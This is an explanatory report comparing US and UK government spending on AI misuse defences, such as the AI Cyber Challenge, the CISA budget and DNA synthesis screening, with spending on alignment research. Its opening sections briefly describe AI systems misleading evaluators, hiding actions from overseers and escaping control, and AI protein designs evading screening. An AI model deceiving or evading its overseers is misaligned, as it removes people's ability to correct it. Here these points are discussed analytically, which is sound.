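# Comparing government spending on AI misuse defences with spending on alignment research

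## What is being compared and how programmes are classified

Governments fund defences against people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm, mainly in cyber security and biology. They spend less on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain correctable. Commentators compare the two budgets to judge whether a government takes misuse or misalignment more seriously. The answer depends heavily on which programmes they count and what kind of figure they use for each. The sum in a press release can be several times what an agency pays out in a year.

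### Misuse, loss of control and alignment research

AI misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm and the system does what that person wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, includes scams, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons in this category. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The biological danger is harder to measure. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

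Loss of control is harm that arises because an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. It can happen without a malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as a kind of malfunction with three preconditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity.

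Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what people intend. This can happen when developers train for a goal that is a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. A system can also generalise wrongly from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

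Writers disagree about how much the term "loss of control" should cover. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events, called it "poorly defined to date". On a loose reading, it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) widens the term differently, arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. This report's definition is narrower than the loose reading because it requires that operators be unable to correct or stop the system.

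The evidence for the two dangers also differs in kind. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, chiefly that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. They considered only systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and warned that loss of control may look less well supported by evidence than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable.

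Alignment research includes interpretability, which examines a model's internal components for signs of trouble, and scalable oversight, which uses some AI systems to check others on tasks too complex for people to judge efficiently. Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI control assume that a model may be misaligned and try to limit the damage through monitoring and restricted access. Uuk and colleagues distinguish alignment from control on the grounds that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, but good enough safeguards may also contain a system that does not. In spending totals, control research belongs with alignment research because both address loss of control.

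Spending on misuse defences does not necessarily protect against loss of control. A filter that stops users from getting answers about pathogens may do nothing against a model that hides its actions from the people overseeing it. The UK's AI Security Institute says that developers do not design misuse safeguards to resist deliberate subversion by misaligned systems.

The two dangers sometimes overlap. For example, someone could misuse an AI system by instructing it to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe it ought to be free. If the system did escape, the case would involve both misuse and loss of control.

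### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The UK founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after companies release them, briefs policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and funds outside research. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.

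These bodies work on both misuse defences and alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one team studying cyber misuse, another studying criminal misuse, and others working on control and alignment. The alignment team concentrates on honesty, reasoning that a deceptive system could hide what its overseers most need to know. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the institute's change of name as part of a shift from broad AI safety towards national security, but the agenda published under the new name still includes loss of control. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year but does not divide it between teams, so the figure does not show how much goes to misuse or alignment.

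### Why people compare the budgets

A government cannot fund everything, so observers read its budget as a ranking of its concerns, and officials encourage this reading. The UK government, for example, presents its "spending priorities" through the Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years (Fox, 2025, *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review?*).

An online forum discussion from December 2024, about why American spending on AI alignment and safety was below $0.1 billion a year, also assumes that a small budget needs explaining. One participant suggested that nobody knew how to spend more, and asked what the existing money had produced. If that is right, low spending reflects doubt about the available projects and is weak evidence of how seriously officials take the risk. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) asks more generally how much governments, companies,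 universities and charities will devote to misuse mitigation and how much to alignment research. It leaves the question open because, in its view, the answer will depend on how widely people come to understand the risks.

### The four classes

The comparison sorts public programmes into four classes:

- AI-specific misuse defence: a programme whose stated purpose is to counter harm that people do with AI.
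- General defence: a cyber or biological defence programme aimed at threats that exist without AI, whether or not it uses AI as a tool.
- Mixed programme: a programme that works on both misuse and loss of control and publishes no split, such as a safety institute's model testing.
- Alignment research: research on making AI systems do what people intend and remain correctable.

This report classifies each programme by its stated purpose, as given in the law, the budget document, the call for proposals or the agency's own description. Where an agency publishes separate amounts for separate purposes, the report classifies each amount separately. The Alignment Project, a grant fund with its own published total, therefore counts as alignment research even though AISI, one of its backers, is a mixed programme.

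Anyone can check a programme's stated purpose. Sorting programmes by likely effect would require judging how each one changes the odds of an attack or an accident, and careful people could easily disagree about that. But using stated purpose gives whoever writes the description some control over the classification. An agency can add "AI" to the title of an old cyber programme when AI is fashionable. Some descriptions also fit more than one class. AISI's agenda, for example, defines the remit of its autonomous systems team as both misuse "escalating out of control" and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

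### Four invented examples

Suppose a health ministry gives hospitals a grant to replace old computers and train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. The grant's stated purpose is to keep hospitals running when criminals attack them. The grant counts as general defence. Some attackers will use AI, and the new computers will help against them too, but hospitals faced such attacks before AI became useful to criminals.

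Suppose a defence agency pays for a tool that uses AI to find flaws in widely used software so that maintainers can fix them before attackers strike. The stated-purpose rule again classifies this as general defence, because software flaws exist without AI and AI is only the means of finding them. Another reasonable rule would classify work as AI-specific misuse defence if experts recommend it as a response to AI-enabled attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI tools that favour defenders, and faster patching of vulnerabilities, among its priorities for cyber misuse, so the tool would qualify under that rule. The US government's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build tools of this kind, is hard to classify for the same reason.

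A third agency tests whether a new model gives its users real help in designing a pathogen. This counts as AI-specific misuse defence because its purpose is to find out whether people could misuse the model. Classifying the test by the capability it measures could make it a mixed programme instead, since knowledge of pathogens would make both a malicious person and a system that had escaped its operators' control more dangerous. Uuk and colleagues make a similar observation about persuasion and autonomous replication, which bear on both dangers, so money spent on testing for them serves two purposes. The pathogen test would also be classed as mixed if a safety institute ran it and published only a total budget.

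The last example is a university grant for methods of detecting when a model deceives the people overseeing it. This is alignment research because the deception is the model's own. AISI does such work, including attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity. A grant to detect cloned voices in telephone fraud would also concern AI and deception, but it would be AI-specific misuse defence because people commit the fraud.

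Reclassifying one programme can change the result a good deal. If the software tool cost $20 million a year, and the pathogen test and the deception grant cost $5 million each, counting the tool as AI-specific rather than general defence would raise the spending ratio (annual misuse-defence spending divided by annual alignment spending) from 1 to 5.

### From request to payment

Two people who classify a programme the same way may still report different amounts for it, because a budget figure means different things at different stages of the budget process. In the United States, the process usually begins when the President asks Congress for a sum, but this request has no legal force.

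Congress then passes two kinds of law, according to a guide to budget terms from the Congressional Budget Office, its budget analysis agency. An authorisation establishes or continues a programme. If the programme depends on annual funding, the authorisation may name a sum that is "authorized to be appropriated", but the money has to come from a later act, an appropriation. This usually provides a set amount for a fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Congress can also appropriate money for an activity that no authorisation covers, and the appropriation serves as the authority for it. If Congress misses the October deadline, it can pass a temporary measure that typically funds programmes at the previous year's level.

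An appropriation allows an agency to take on obligations, which are binding commitments to pay, such as signed contracts or grants. The agency often has one or several years to do so before the unused money expires, though Congress can cancel it sooner. An outlay is a payment made to meet an obligation.

A journalist could truthfully report any of five figures as the funding for a single grant programme. In an invented example, the President requests $100 million for alignment research grants. Congress authorises up to $80 million and appropriates $50 million. The agency signs grants worth $45 million and lets the remainder expire. Universities draw $15 million of the grant money in the first year and the rest later.

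The British stages match these only roughly.

| US stage | What it means | Rough UK equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The President asks for a sum | A department's bid to the Treasury |
| Authorisation | A law permits a programme but provides no money | A specific enabling law, where one exists |
| Appropriation | A law provides the money | The yearly Supply and Appropriation Acts |
| Obligation | An agency makes a binding commitment to pay | A signed contract or grant agreement |
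| Outlay | The agency pays | Outturn, the official record of actual spending |

The Spending Review has no exact American counterpart. Ministers negotiate it with the Treasury, and Members of Parliament can question it but do not vote on it. As Fox explains, the sums become law only through the Estimates, the formal requests for money that the government puts to the House of Commons each financial year. The British financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, so financial year "2026" covers different months in the two countries.

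According to HM Treasury's official manual, *Supply Estimates* (2026), a department's unused authority to spend lapses at the end of the financial year. Parliament votes on broad limits for each department but not on how the department divides the money within them. Officials can move funds between activities under the same limit, subject to some controls. The published figure for a small programme, such as an AI grant fund, may therefore be a plan that the department can change without a fresh vote.

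The limits are also ceilings, so the OBR (Office for Budget Responsibility), the UK's official forecaster, has to predict how much departments will spend relative to them. Figures for actual spending, called outturn, appear much later. The May 2026 release of HM Treasury's *Public spending statistics* ended with the financial year 2024-25. Anyone comparing programmes announced in 2026 therefore has to work mostly from plans.

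### Four counting errors

The UK government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026, and anyone classifying its funding could make each of the four common mistakes. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) opens with the figure "up to £300mn". Of this, £100 million is government money, and the companies OpenAI and Anthropic account for the other £200 million.

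Part of the £300 million is in-kind contributions rather than cash, a distinction Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The companies are offering computing and model credits, access to their models and, in Anthropic's case, technical support. Credits can be useful to a laboratory, but it cannot pay salaries with them, and their stated value depends on prices that the company sets. The companies' share does not count in a comparison of government spending.

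The lab is easy to double count because two parts of government announced it on the same day. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the lab's £100 million within a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Adding the two announcements together would give £265 million and count the lab's £100 million twice. Joint funds can also be double counted. The Alignment Project has backing from companies, philanthropies and several governments, and its total would appear more than once if each backer's country counted the full amount.

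A figure described as "up to" some amount is a ceiling, but people often repeat it as though it were the actual amount. Anthropic's contribution to the lab is "up to £100 million" and could turn out smaller. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project, but its first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Multiplying the number of projects by the ceiling would more than double the true total. The AI Security Institute says its Challenge Fund also has a ceiling, of £200,000 per project.

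The remaining error is to compare a total for several years with a sum for one year. HM Treasury's announcement lists £10 million per year for work on AI and jobs, and an additional £120 million for AISI with no stated period. If the £120 million covers three years, its annualised amount (the total divided by the number of years) is £40 million; if it covers four, the amount is £30 million. The £100 million for the Biosecurity Lab also has no stated period. Spread over four years, it would be £25 million a year, a twelfth of the figure at the top of the Cabinet Office's page.

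## US cyber defence: the AI Cyber Challenge and the federal cyber agency's budget

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered about $30 million in prizes for AI systems that repair software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps infrastructure operators defend theirs, received $2.6 billion for fiscal 2026 alone. The White House wants to cut CISA's budget, and published figures for the cut range from $118 million to $707 million.

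### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, programs that search software for security flaws and write repairs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind.

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Machines found and fixed flaws in that contest too, but only in simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. In the new contest, teams applied large language models to real open-source software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and hospitals, power plants and water systems depend on it.

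DARPA received nearly 40 systems for the semifinal in August 2024 and tested them all on the same five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx (DARPA, 2024). The organisers had planted flaws in the code. The seven best teams won $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. They included university groups, small security companies and Team Atlanta, a partnership of Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

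The final had four rounds in 2025, and only the last one counted. After each practice round, the organisers gave each team the data from its own system so it could make changes. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved commercial language models and the computing resources they needed to run.

A system could earn points in four ways:

- submitting an input that crashes the program, which proves that a flaw is real
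- submitting a patch, a change to the source code that removes the flaw
- assessing a bug report
- linking a flaw, patch and report that belong together.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge awarded three times as many points for patching a flaw as for finding one, provided that the software still worked afterwards (DARPA, 2025). Some points decreased over time to reward speed.

Accuracy also mattered. The contest's manager, Andrew Carney, released a breakdown of the scores in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. Team Atlanta won easily with 393 points. The components of Theori's score add up to 227 and those of Trail of Bits to 220, but after deductions Theori finished third, behind Trail of Bits. Only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits. That difference would matter to a maintainer who has to check every suggested patch by hand.

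Teams had to agree to publish their systems under a recognised open-source licence before they could accept prizes or enter the final. DARPA has since confirmed that all seven finalists' systems are public.

### What the systems found and fixed

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
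| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Many accounts of the final give a total of 70 planted flaws, the number DARPA used when it announced the winners. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported success rates based on that total, 77% for finding flaws and 61% for patching them. The competition's administrator later reviewed the count and reduced it to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected rates, including a patching rate of 68% of all planted flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

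The large improvement from the semifinal to the final reflects more than the teams' engineering. The final used different tasks, drawn from 28 code repositories instead of five, and the teams had three practice rounds. They could also use commercial language models that had not existed a year earlier.

The 18 real flaws are better evidence of practical value because nobody had planted them for the systems to find. Twelve were in Java software and six in C software. The teams produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, although the software's maintainers independently found and fixed one of the six. The failure to patch the C flaws is a serious gap because C is the main language of the Linux kernel and much other low-level software.

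DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task. It contrasted this with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. In Carney's slides, the $152 is the cost of one successful submission of any of the four kinds, so a single flaw could incur that cost several times. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the scored round, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overstates the cost of running a single system, since all seven teams were working on the same flaws. Neither figure includes the engineers' pay over two years.

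A system that writes a patch in 45 minutes is of little help to a hospital that needs a year to install it. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, said at the AI Cyber Challenge awards that patching a flaw in health care takes 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Hospitals run old, specialised devices that they cannot easily shut down.

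### What the government paid

DARPA put the total prize money at $29.5 million. The semifinal accounts for $14 million of this and the final for $8.5 million, of which Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. DARPA did not itemise the other $7 million in its announcements of the two rounds. At the final, the organisers added $1.4 million for teams that get their technology into software used in critical infrastructure, bringing the total to $30.9 million if teams earn all of it.

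The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research, joined the contest in March 2024 and committed $20 million. At least some of that money is already in the prize total, because ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* describes it as going "towards the competition's prizes" and towards helping teams put their technology to use. ARPA-H does not give the split, so the two agencies' combined commitment lies somewhere between DARPA's $30.9 million and $50.9 million, the sum of both agencies' figures. The lower figure is safer to use because it counts no dollar twice. Spread over the contest's two years, it comes to about $15.5 million a year.

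Even that leaves out the cost of running the contest. DARPA had to prepare the challenges, build the computing infrastructure, verify the results and stage an exhibition that drew more than 12,500 visits in 2024. This work made the full public cost higher than the prize money alone, but DARPA's prize announcements give no amount for any of it.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in language model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. The figures above exclude these donations, which total $1.05 million.

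### Is it a defence against AI misuse?

The contest counts as general defence by its stated purpose, like the hypothetical flaw-finding tool in the previous section. DARPA set out to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and a team's score did not depend on whether an attacker would need AI to exploit the flaws. ARPA-H justified its involvement by citing a 300% rise in ransomware attacks on American health care over a decade, and for most of that decade criminals had no capable language models.

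DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, gave a reason to count it differently. He said that current methods of finding and patching flaws were slow and expensive, and relied on too few people, "especially as adversaries use AI to amplify their exploits". If attackers can use AI to find flaws in hours and maintainers take weeks to repair them, attackers will usually be able to exploit the flaws first. On this view, AI has created the need to fix flaws automatically, even though the flaws themselves are old.

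One test of these views is whether the government would have paid for the contest if attackers had no AI. The Cyber Grand Challenge suggests it would have, since DARPA paid for automated repair a decade ago without that threat. Winchell's argument may still justify spending more on such work now. The contest's effect on misuse is also uncertain, because a system that can prove a flaw exists can help an attacker exploit it, and anyone can now download all seven systems.

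Accepting Winchell's argument would add about $15.5 million a year to the total for AI-specific misuse defence during the two-year contest, and very little after that. The only follow-on funding the organisers announced with the results was $1.4 million for deployment.

The President's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes new money for cyber security and AI, but neither of the main examples is a successor to the AI Cyber Challenge. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) lists $15.2 million for a Treasury office, to cover cyber capabilities, sanctions and work on illicit finance, and $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, including seven supercomputers. The Energy Department money is for building and using AI, and has no stated connection to stopping its misuse.

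### Why the proposed cut to CISA has several sizes

The White House published its 2027 budget request on 3 April 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's chapter on CISA's parent department, *Department of Homeland Security*, lists a $707 million cut to CISA, but a separate appendix implied a cut of about $360 million. CyberScoop asked both the agency and the department to explain the difference and received no immediate answer, according to its article *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026).

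Most of the difference is between gross and net cuts. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) used a more detailed budget document to show that the White House wanted to end or shrink about $700 million of CISA's programmes while moving other work into the agency. The largest transfer was roughly $300 million from the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

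The $360 million figure seems to cover only part of CISA's budget. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* shows the operations account falling from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion, a drop of $360 million. Procurement falls by another $69 million, and research rises by $43 million because of the transferred work, for a net cut of $386 million.

The size of the proposed change also depends on the baseline. When the White House prepared the request, Congress had not yet passed the department's 2026 funding, so officials compared their plan with the temporary level, which was close to 2025's. Congress then enacted a lower amount on 30 April. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) gives the request as $2.487 billion, which is only $118 million below the 2026 law and $109 million more than the White House had requested for CISA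 the year before.

| Figure for the cut | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $707 million | Programme cuts, before counting money moved into CISA |
| About $360 million | The fall in the operations account |
| $386 million | The fall in CISA's whole budget from the 2025 level of $2.873 billion |
| $118 million | The fall in CISA's whole budget from the 2026 law's $2.605 billion |

The smallest figure understates the cut to CISA's existing work. About $300 million of the request is transferred money for functions new to the agency. Congress had just moved $274 million of the same office's activities to the federal emergency agency and the department's headquarters. Without the $300 million transfer, CISA would have about $2.19 billion for its existing work, about $420 million less than under the 2026 law. This is a rough estimate because the published transfer figure is rounded.

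The largest figure overstates the loss to cyber defence. It includes programmes on school safety, bomb prevention and the inspection of chemical plants, and CyberScoop found that CISA had already closed some of the activities the White House was proposing to end. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 301 of the posts to be cut were vacant.

Some of the proposed cuts would nevertheless reduce protection against attackers, whether or not they use AI. CISA would lose $19.3 million for assessing the defences of infrastructure operators, and could carry out 240 fewer penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a network to find its weaknesses. A centre that models infrastructure risks, including those from emerging technologies, would lose most of its budget. The request would also take $15.2 million from the part of CISA that hunts for intruders and manages vulnerabilities, but would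 add $66 million for a programme that monitors federal networks.

### What Congress did

Congress had already scaled back one large proposed cut to CISA's budget. For fiscal 2026 the White House sought to cut about $491 million, according to MeriTalk. In January 2026 negotiators agreed on $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than the agency's existing budget, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). The enacted amount was $268 million below the 2025 level, a little over half of the cut the White House had sought.

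To keep the agency from shrinking, the negotiators also set aside $20 million for hiring into critical positions. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reported that they told CISA to keep enough staff for its legal duties, at least ten regional offices and a cyber security adviser for every state.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* proposed $2.4 billion for CISA in 2027, including $694 million for cyber operations. It would also redirect $100 million of older appropriations to the agency's core work. House Appropriations Committee Democrats (2026) put the cut to CISA's budget at more than $250 million. The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 on 11 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released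 its own version on 12 November.

Neither version had become law when the fiscal year began on 1 October. The government started the year under a temporary funding act, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend. As of early December 2026, the President's figures for CISA remain a request.

### Does the United States fund misuse defence generously?

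The comparison depends mostly on whether CISA's budget counts as spending on misuse defence. The agency's 2026 appropriation is almost 170 times the AI Cyber Challenge's annual prize money. If general cyber defence counts, the United States spends billions of dollars a year on misuse defence and would still do so under any of the proposals for 2027. A strict definition excludes both CISA's budget and the challenge, which leaves very little of the cyber spending described here.

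CISA's budget fell in 2026, and both the White House and the House committee want to cut it again in 2027. These cuts undermine the claim that the government is spending more on cyber defence because it fears AI misuse. Civilian cyber security spending across the government would fall much less steeply, from about $12.5 billion to $12.2 billion, according to tables the White House released with its request. Those totals exclude military and intelligence work, much of it classified.

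The White House says it is cutting CISA's budget because the agency duplicates other programmes and engaged in censorship, a charge that goes back to its work on election misinformation. Under the previous administration, CISA denied ever having a censorship programme. Because the dispute is about the agency's past conduct and proper role, the cuts are poor evidence of how seriously the government takes AI misuse.

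Appropriations may also overstate what CISA can do. The agency had 3,395 staff in September 2024 and 2,285 at the end of March 2026, a fall of about a third. Even the White House's reduced budget for 2027 would pay for 2,865 positions. Unless CISA can hire several hundred people, it will struggle to turn its funding into working defences.

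## US biodefence and DNA synthesis screening

The United States spends billions of dollars a year, through health and defence accounts, on vaccines, drugs, stockpiles and research against biological attack. It also sets rules on who may buy made-to-order DNA, and companies bear most of the cost of following them. Officials have explicitly linked the DNA rules to AI, but the large accounts predate useful language models, so a comparison limited to spending linked to AI leaves out nearly all the money.

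### How DNA synthesis screening works

A laboratory can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence it wants, written as a string of chemical letters known as nucleotides. The company builds the molecule and posts it. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook University used this kind of material to make infectious poliovirus without any live virus to start from. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in the RAND history *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace policymakers' concern to that experiment. The Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) gives the official reason for concern, which is that someone who wants to do harm no longer needs access to the natural organism.

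When an order arrives, screening software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and flags anything that matches a "sequence of concern". Many harmless organisms share stretches of DNA with dangerous ones, so a crude comparison produces many false alarms. The 2024 federal framework dealt with this by exempting any sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

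The company also verifies every customer's identity, and looks more closely at anyone whose order contains a sequence of concern. A reviewer might ask whether the customer's institution exists and whether the stated project fits the person's job. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and report the customer to the authorities.

Benchtop synthesisers complicate this process because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no company sees each order. The manufacturer can check the buyer at the time of sale, but afterwards the machine itself has to screen what its user asks it to make.

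Some companies screen orders better than others. In a test published in May 2024, researchers found that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main screening body. The consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and said that its members had screened them correctly. A customer check should approve a real laboratory, but the test shows little about how the same companies would treat an unknown customer.

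### How AI affects screening

Software that compares orders with a list of known threats works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one of them, but AI design tools can produce proteins that don't resemble any. In October 2025, a team that included scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that these tools could help a designer get past some screening programs. The team also helped develop a software patch. Epstein and colleagues report that the patched programs flagged 97% of the malicious sequences in a second attempt.

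The patch greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it, since one missed order could in principle matter. Having the DNA, however, is only an early step towards a working pathogen. Some biosecurity specialists have long stressed that the later steps are difficult and that an attacker could obtain a pathogen in other ways. Language models may make these steps easier if they can guide a less skilled person through the laboratory work. That is a reason to screen orders more strictly even if the design tools never improve.

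AI can also help screeners, for example by predicting what a sequence does, so that a company can recognise a harmful function it has never seen before. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that standards based on function will resist AI-designed threats better than fixed lists. Screening tools also need independent testing, because otherwise a company could comply with a screening rule while using software that misses many threats.

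Google DeepMind has tried a different method, watermarking AI-generated proteins. Its proof of concept, SynthID Bio, does this without degrading the proteins' function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. A DNA company could use the watermark to trace a design to the AI tool that made it. But the method depends on toolmakers adopting it, and a missing watermark would not show that a sequence was safe.

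### Who pays for screening

Screening software costs less than reviewing the orders it flags, which takes someone who knows enough biology to judge them. That person's time costs the same whatever the DNA sells for, so as the price of synthesis has fallen, screening has become a larger share of the cost of producing short pieces of DNA.

Companies argued about the cost of screening long before the current AI boom. In 2009 one industry group wrote a code of conduct that relied on human experts to examine matches. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that checked automatically against a selected list, with no human analysis. Critics said it would miss too much, and its backers withdrew it within months.

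A company that screens carefully also risks losing customers to one that does not, which helps explain why some large suppliers want the government to regulate them. A law that covered every seller would impose the cost of screening on their competitors too. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that established companies could shape the rules to suit themselves and make it harder for small ones to enter the market.

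The government's costs are smaller and come from work that companies cannot easily do alone. Companies have asked it for a shared, annotated database of dangerous sequences, which would save each of them from building its own. The work also includes writing technical standards, testing screening software and sending trial orders to see whether suppliers catch them. These tasks need specialist staff but cost little compared with a vaccine stockpile.

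Experts disagree about whether screening is worthwhile. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that considers screening requirements largely symbolic, because universities and funding agencies already supervise the researchers who buy most of the DNA. Others value screening mainly because it protects the industry, which would suffer badly if someone used its products in an attack. A third group expects AI to enable more people to obtain pandemic weapons and wants every order screened. The three views imply very different budgets, and the dispute depends on how many capable people would try to cause such harm.

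### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

For most of this period, American screening was voluntary. The health department issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but no enforceable rule made companies follow it. They still had to avoid supplying certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorised customers, as *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out.

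President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and told agencies to make compliance a condition of research grants. OSTP presented its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology.

From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funds were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. In the first stage, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. The second stage, planned for October 2026, would lower the threshold to 50 and add other checks, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

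This condition could influence much of the market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money. But suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Biden's order had asked the standards agency NIST to develop specifications and ways of verifying compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither agency had finished by January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order.

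Trump signed his own order on biological research on 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for a plan to extend screening to research without federal funding. Epstein and colleagues say the order rescinded the framework, but ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. Some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they no longer knew which rules applied.

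The White House missed its August 2025 deadline by 15 months. It continued to describe screening as a priority, both in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in a memo on research priorities for the fiscal 2027 budget, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Such memos guide agencies' budget requests but do not provide funding. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) demanding mandatory screening.

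The replacement policy finally appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main terms:

- Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
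- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to police their purchasing. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new policy is much stricter than the 2024 framework because someone other than the supplier will test the software. It still applies only to federally funded buyers. A private company or individual can buy from an uncertified supplier, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to accept the cost of certification. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage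 in the journal *Science*).

### The money for NIST

The new policy gives NIST most of the government's work. The agency must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both software and suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions. The cost of that work will not appear in any federal screening budget.

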